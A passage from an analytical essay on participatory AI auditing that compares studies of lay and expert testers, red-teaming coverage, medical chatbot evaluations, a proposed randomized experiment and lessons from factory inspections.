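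The share of findings that are confirmed depends on who reviews them. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked medical professionals, students and AI researchers to check chatbots' answers to medical questions, then sent 834 passages, nearly all of them disputed, to two kinds of adjudicator. Medical experts found an error in 84% of the passages, and fact-checkers, who looked for published evidence, found one in 75%. When two medical experts reviewed the same passage, they disagreed 19% of the time. An audit report should say who confirmed the findings, because an auditor could raise the confirmation rate by nine percentage points by hiring medical experts instead of fact-checkers.

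### Different testers on the same system

*STAR* came closest to measuring whether a tester's membership in an affected group matters. In the study, 225 people tried to make a language model break its rules, producing 8,360 conversations. Group members and outsiders did not differ significantly in their success at eliciting hate speech or stereotypes about the group.

Group members and outsiders did judge the results differently. Group members said the model had broken the rules in 45% of conversations, compared with 39% for outsiders. The gap was larger for hate speech (50% against 41%), while the gap for stereotypes (44% against 41%) could be due to chance. Group members objected more often to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders objected more often when the model failed to challenge a user's offensive remark.

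If this result holds elsewhere, an auditor who can recruit only a few group members should ask them to judge output and let others write the attacks, which would also spare the group members some distress. But the study can't show how many of the extra objections were false alarms, because no independent list of right answers exists. The researchers give priority to the people whom the output insults, which is sensible as a matter of legitimacy but doesn't show whether those people's judgments are accurate.

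Morales-Navarro, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning AI Auditing*, compared amateurs with experts more directly. Fourteen teenagers audited the image model behind TikTok's filters, which redraws a person's photo to match a written prompt. They chose 25 occupations, wrote four prompts for each and ran every prompt on 12 photos, making 1,200 tests. Three researchers with auditing experience then analysed the same images:

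| Result | Teenagers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenters who looked like men | 91.7% | 94% |
| Rappers who looked like men | 96% | 96% |
| Fast food workers who looked like women | 80% | 75% |
| Priests who looked like men | 100% | 83% |

The researchers and the teenagers reached largely the same conclusions about gender. The main exception was priests, perhaps because the researchers had a separate category for ambiguous faces and the teenagers who counted priests did not.

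Five of the teenagers' six groups also examined age, which was not in their original plan and which professional audits of this kind seldom cover. When the researchers checked, they found that the model had changed signs of age in 47% of images and apparent race in 13%. But only two groups looked at race, and they missed some of what the researchers found, such as a change in apparent race in 19% of the carpenters. In total, the teenagers analysed 13 of the 25 occupations.

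The comparison was not blind, because the researchers had run the workshop, proposed the joint hypothesis and read the teenagers' reports before doing their own analysis. Their judgments were also an imperfect standard. They agreed with each other only about half the time on whether the model had changed someone's skin tone, so they replaced that question with a broader one about race.

Laypeople did much worse at judging medical accuracy. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five physicians rated chatbots' answers to questions written in the style of a patient. The laypeople liked all the chatbots about equally, while the physicians saw clear differences in accuracy and potential harm. A lay panel would have been little help in choosing the safest chatbot. But laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate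 and complete, which the physicians' ratings alone wouldn't have revealed. The laypeople were about 25 on average and half were studying for a bachelor's degree, so older or sicker people might have answered differently.

Some studies involve several groups but make their contributions hard to separate. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT in explaining complex medical reports to patients* (2024), five clinicians and eight laypeople commented on ChatGPT's explanations of cancer reports. The laypeople had to imagine that they had cancer. Five people who had actually had cancer joined a later workshop, where they discussed the answers with clinicians and computer scientists. Mixed discussions may well produce better ideas, but they make it difficult to tell which participants noticed which problems.

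### What users report and testers seldom try

*STAR* also compared three sets of red-teaming conversations with conversations that ordinary users had flagged as undesirable. Software sorted all of them into 20 subjects. Advice and recommendations made up 30% of the flagged conversations but no more than 1.3% of any red-teaming set. The red-teamers had different instructions, and the software may have picked up differences in style as well as subject. Even so, an audit based only on the red-teaming conversations would have barely covered the subject that users flagged most.

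*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on a much larger scale. The researchers used a language model to find 575,000 Reddit posts about harm from AI and sort them into a list of harms, then compared that list with one that experts had compiled at MIT. The Reddit list fully covered 13 of the experts' 24 categories, partly covered eight and missed three, including the concentration of power. It also included harms that the experts' list lacked, such as unfair pay algorithms for gig workers and grief when a company discontinues an AI companion.

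The Reddit list is noisy. In a check of 50 posts the filter had accepted, about three in ten were not about AI harm. The model also tagged 45% of the collection as user frustration, much of it routine complaints about products. Reddit's users are younger, more male and more American than the general population, so the list covers some affected groups poorly. Since the list concerns AI in general, auditors can use it to decide what to test, but not to show that a particular system has a given fault.

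Much of the case for participation rests on examples and opinions rather than measurements. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* repeats the common claim that expert audits often miss serious problems that users quickly notice after release. The examples are real, but faults that experts catch before release seldom become public, so the examples can't show whether experts or users catch more.

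Practitioners' praise for WeAudit's reports is also opinion, as is much of the evidence in Ojewale, Steed and colleagues' *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024). The researchers interviewed 35 audit practitioners and catalogued 390 tools. Only 45 of the tools helped people discover harms, and few helped people press an organisation to make changes. This is good evidence of a gap in the available tools, but nobody measured whether filling it would lead to more corrections.

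### An experiment that would isolate participation

A fair test would compare whole audits that differ only in whether affected people take part. The electricity supplier's chatbot suits this better than the readmission score, because many teams can test identical copies at once without telephoning the same patients. The experiment could work like this:

1. The researchers freeze one version of the chatbot and plant ten faults in it. They give every audit team the same documents, £20,000 and four weeks.
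2. They assign 75 teams at random to three groups of 25. Every team must spend £6,000 of its budget on extra help. The first group hires more professional testers, the second hires customers who have struggled with their bills, and the third hires members of the public who haven't.
3. An editor who doesn't know which team wrote what puts every finding into the same format, links duplicates and removes clues such as "when I was in debt".
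4. Testers rerun each finding. Two panels, one of energy advisers and one of customers who took no part in the audits, rate the severity of those that testers confirm.
5. The supplier receives the confirmed findings in the same format. Six months later, the researchers check which faults it has corrected.

The third group matters because any new tester may notice something. If affected customers find no more faults than other members of the public, the benefit comes from having extra people, not from the customers' experience. The two panels matter because Cecil and Freedman found that different judges confirm different things. The planted faults give the researchers some known right answers, but researchers can plant only faults they have already thought of, so they also need to count the unexpected ones.

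Suppose teams without affected customers confirm six serious faults on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5. With 25 teams in each group, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average increase of two confirmed faults, and the audits alone would cost £1.5 million. Detecting an increase of one fault would take about 98 teams per group. Each audit counts as one result however many people take part, so a workshop with 17 teenagers is closer to one result than to 17.

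Existing studies fall well short of this standard. *STAR* had a control group of outsiders, but it compared individual attackers and judges within one exercise. The teenagers and researchers in the TikTok study analysed the same images, but without random assignment or blind assessment. WeAudit had no comparison group, and the test of Human-Agent Audit Collaboration compared students with and without AI agents. Neither the PHAWM workshops nor Solyst and colleagues' audits with teenagers included a parallel expert audit. Of the 161 industry studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, only two reported controlled experiments.

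Parts of the design are already routine elsewhere. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), 15 physicians assessed chatbot answers labelled with random identifiers. Auditors could have the findings of a single audit assessed the same way at little cost, without waiting for a £1.5 million experiment.

### Lessons from factory inspections

Clothing brands and other buyers have long sent auditors to check working conditions in their suppliers' factories. Short, Toffel and Hugill, in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit, when the team had visited before, when its members had less training or experience, and when they were all men.

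The pattern doesn't prove that payment made auditors lenient, because factories that pay for their own audits might be better run. But Human Rights Watch cites another study that found leniency when the monitored company pays, and auditors told the organisation that they had been asked to delete findings or share the serious ones outside the report.

Interviewing workers doesn't make an audit reliable if they have reason to lie. AsiaGlobal Online reports that workers told investigators from Transparentem, which examines conditions in supply chains, that they had hidden violations from auditors to protect their jobs. They feared brands would cancel orders if the factory failed the audit.

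A made-up example shows how much the interview setting could matter. Suppose 30% of workers have gone without overtime pay, and one in ten of those will say so inside the factory. Ten interviews then have about a 26% chance of revealing the problem. If half would say so somewhere safe, the chance rises to 80%. The auditor would need more than 50 interviews inside the factory to match that.

*Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (2025), a report by the campaign group Partners for Dignity and Rights, describes disasters at sites that auditing firms had approved, including a factory collapse in Bangladesh that killed more than 1,100 people. For several other cases, the report compares commercial audits with earlier investigations by the Worker Rights Consortium. The consortium works with local worker organisations, interviews people away from the factory, publishes its findings and takes no payment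 for its investigations from suppliers or brands. The comparison is damning for the auditing firms, but the campaigners chose cases in which they thought the firms had failed. The consortium's method also differs from the firms' in several ways, so nobody can tell how much of its success comes from the interviews.

Money and fear probably affect what people tell AI auditors, too. A delivery driver may not criticise the pay algorithm while a manager listens, and a nurse may play down a tool's faults if its failure would cost the ward money. Auditors should interview workers away from work, through an organisation the workers trust, and shouldn't let the company choose who is interviewed.

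Other parts of the comparison are weaker. Factory auditors check conditions against a written code, and workers usually know if the fire exit is locked or their wages are late. A rejected job applicant may not know that software scored the application, and rejected applicants don't share a workplace where an investigator could find them.

### Cost, noise and delay

This evidence gives good grounds for doubting that participation improves audits. Recruiting, paying and protecting participants takes money from testing, laypeople may be poor judges of technical danger, and the supplier may replace the model before a panel has met three times. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes annotators whose harm ratings differed by 100 points between prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Rowe and colleagues call participatory methods resource-intensive, narrow in scope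 and slow compared with how quickly companies release AI systems.

AI testers are also cheap and fast. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 passages to adjudicators, 389 of them only because a language model had flagged an error that the human readers had missed. On this view, an auditor with £6,000 to spare should spend it on more automated tests and an expert to check them.

The best argument for including affected users, rather than more experts, is that each additional tester of the same kind finds fewer new faults. Suppose a system has 20 serious faults, of which experts could recognise 14, and each expert independently finds half of those 14. On average, one expert finds seven, two find 10.5, three find 12.25, and a fourth adds fewer than one. If a customer panel finds half of the six faults that experts can't recognise, it adds three. The panel is therefore more useful than the fourth expert,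 even if it also produces some false alarms. Automated testers have the same limit if they share the experts' blind spots. The language model in Cecil and Freedman's study missed about a quarter of the errors that the medical experts upheld.

The auditor can also limit noise by giving different groups different decisions. The hospital, for example, could divide them among patients, doctors and the auditor. A standing panel reduces delay because the auditor doesn't have to recruit again for each version. Skipping consultation doesn't always save time, as OpenAI found when it had to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

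This reply holds only if affected people can recognise serious faults that experts can't. The teenagers' interest in age and the gig workers' complaints suggest that such faults exist, but no study shows how many a typical system has. The cost of finding them is just as uncertain. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reviewed a series of red-teaming exercises and found no complete report of monetary costs for any of them, so there is no reliable figure for the cost per confirmed fault even for the expert testing that participation would replace.

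Scepticism about participation is most justified when the audit's question is narrow and already settled. If the law asks only for the ratio between men's and women's selection rates, consulting applicants won't make the calculation more accurate. Applicants could question the choice of ratio, but that helps only if the auditor is free to change what the audit measures.
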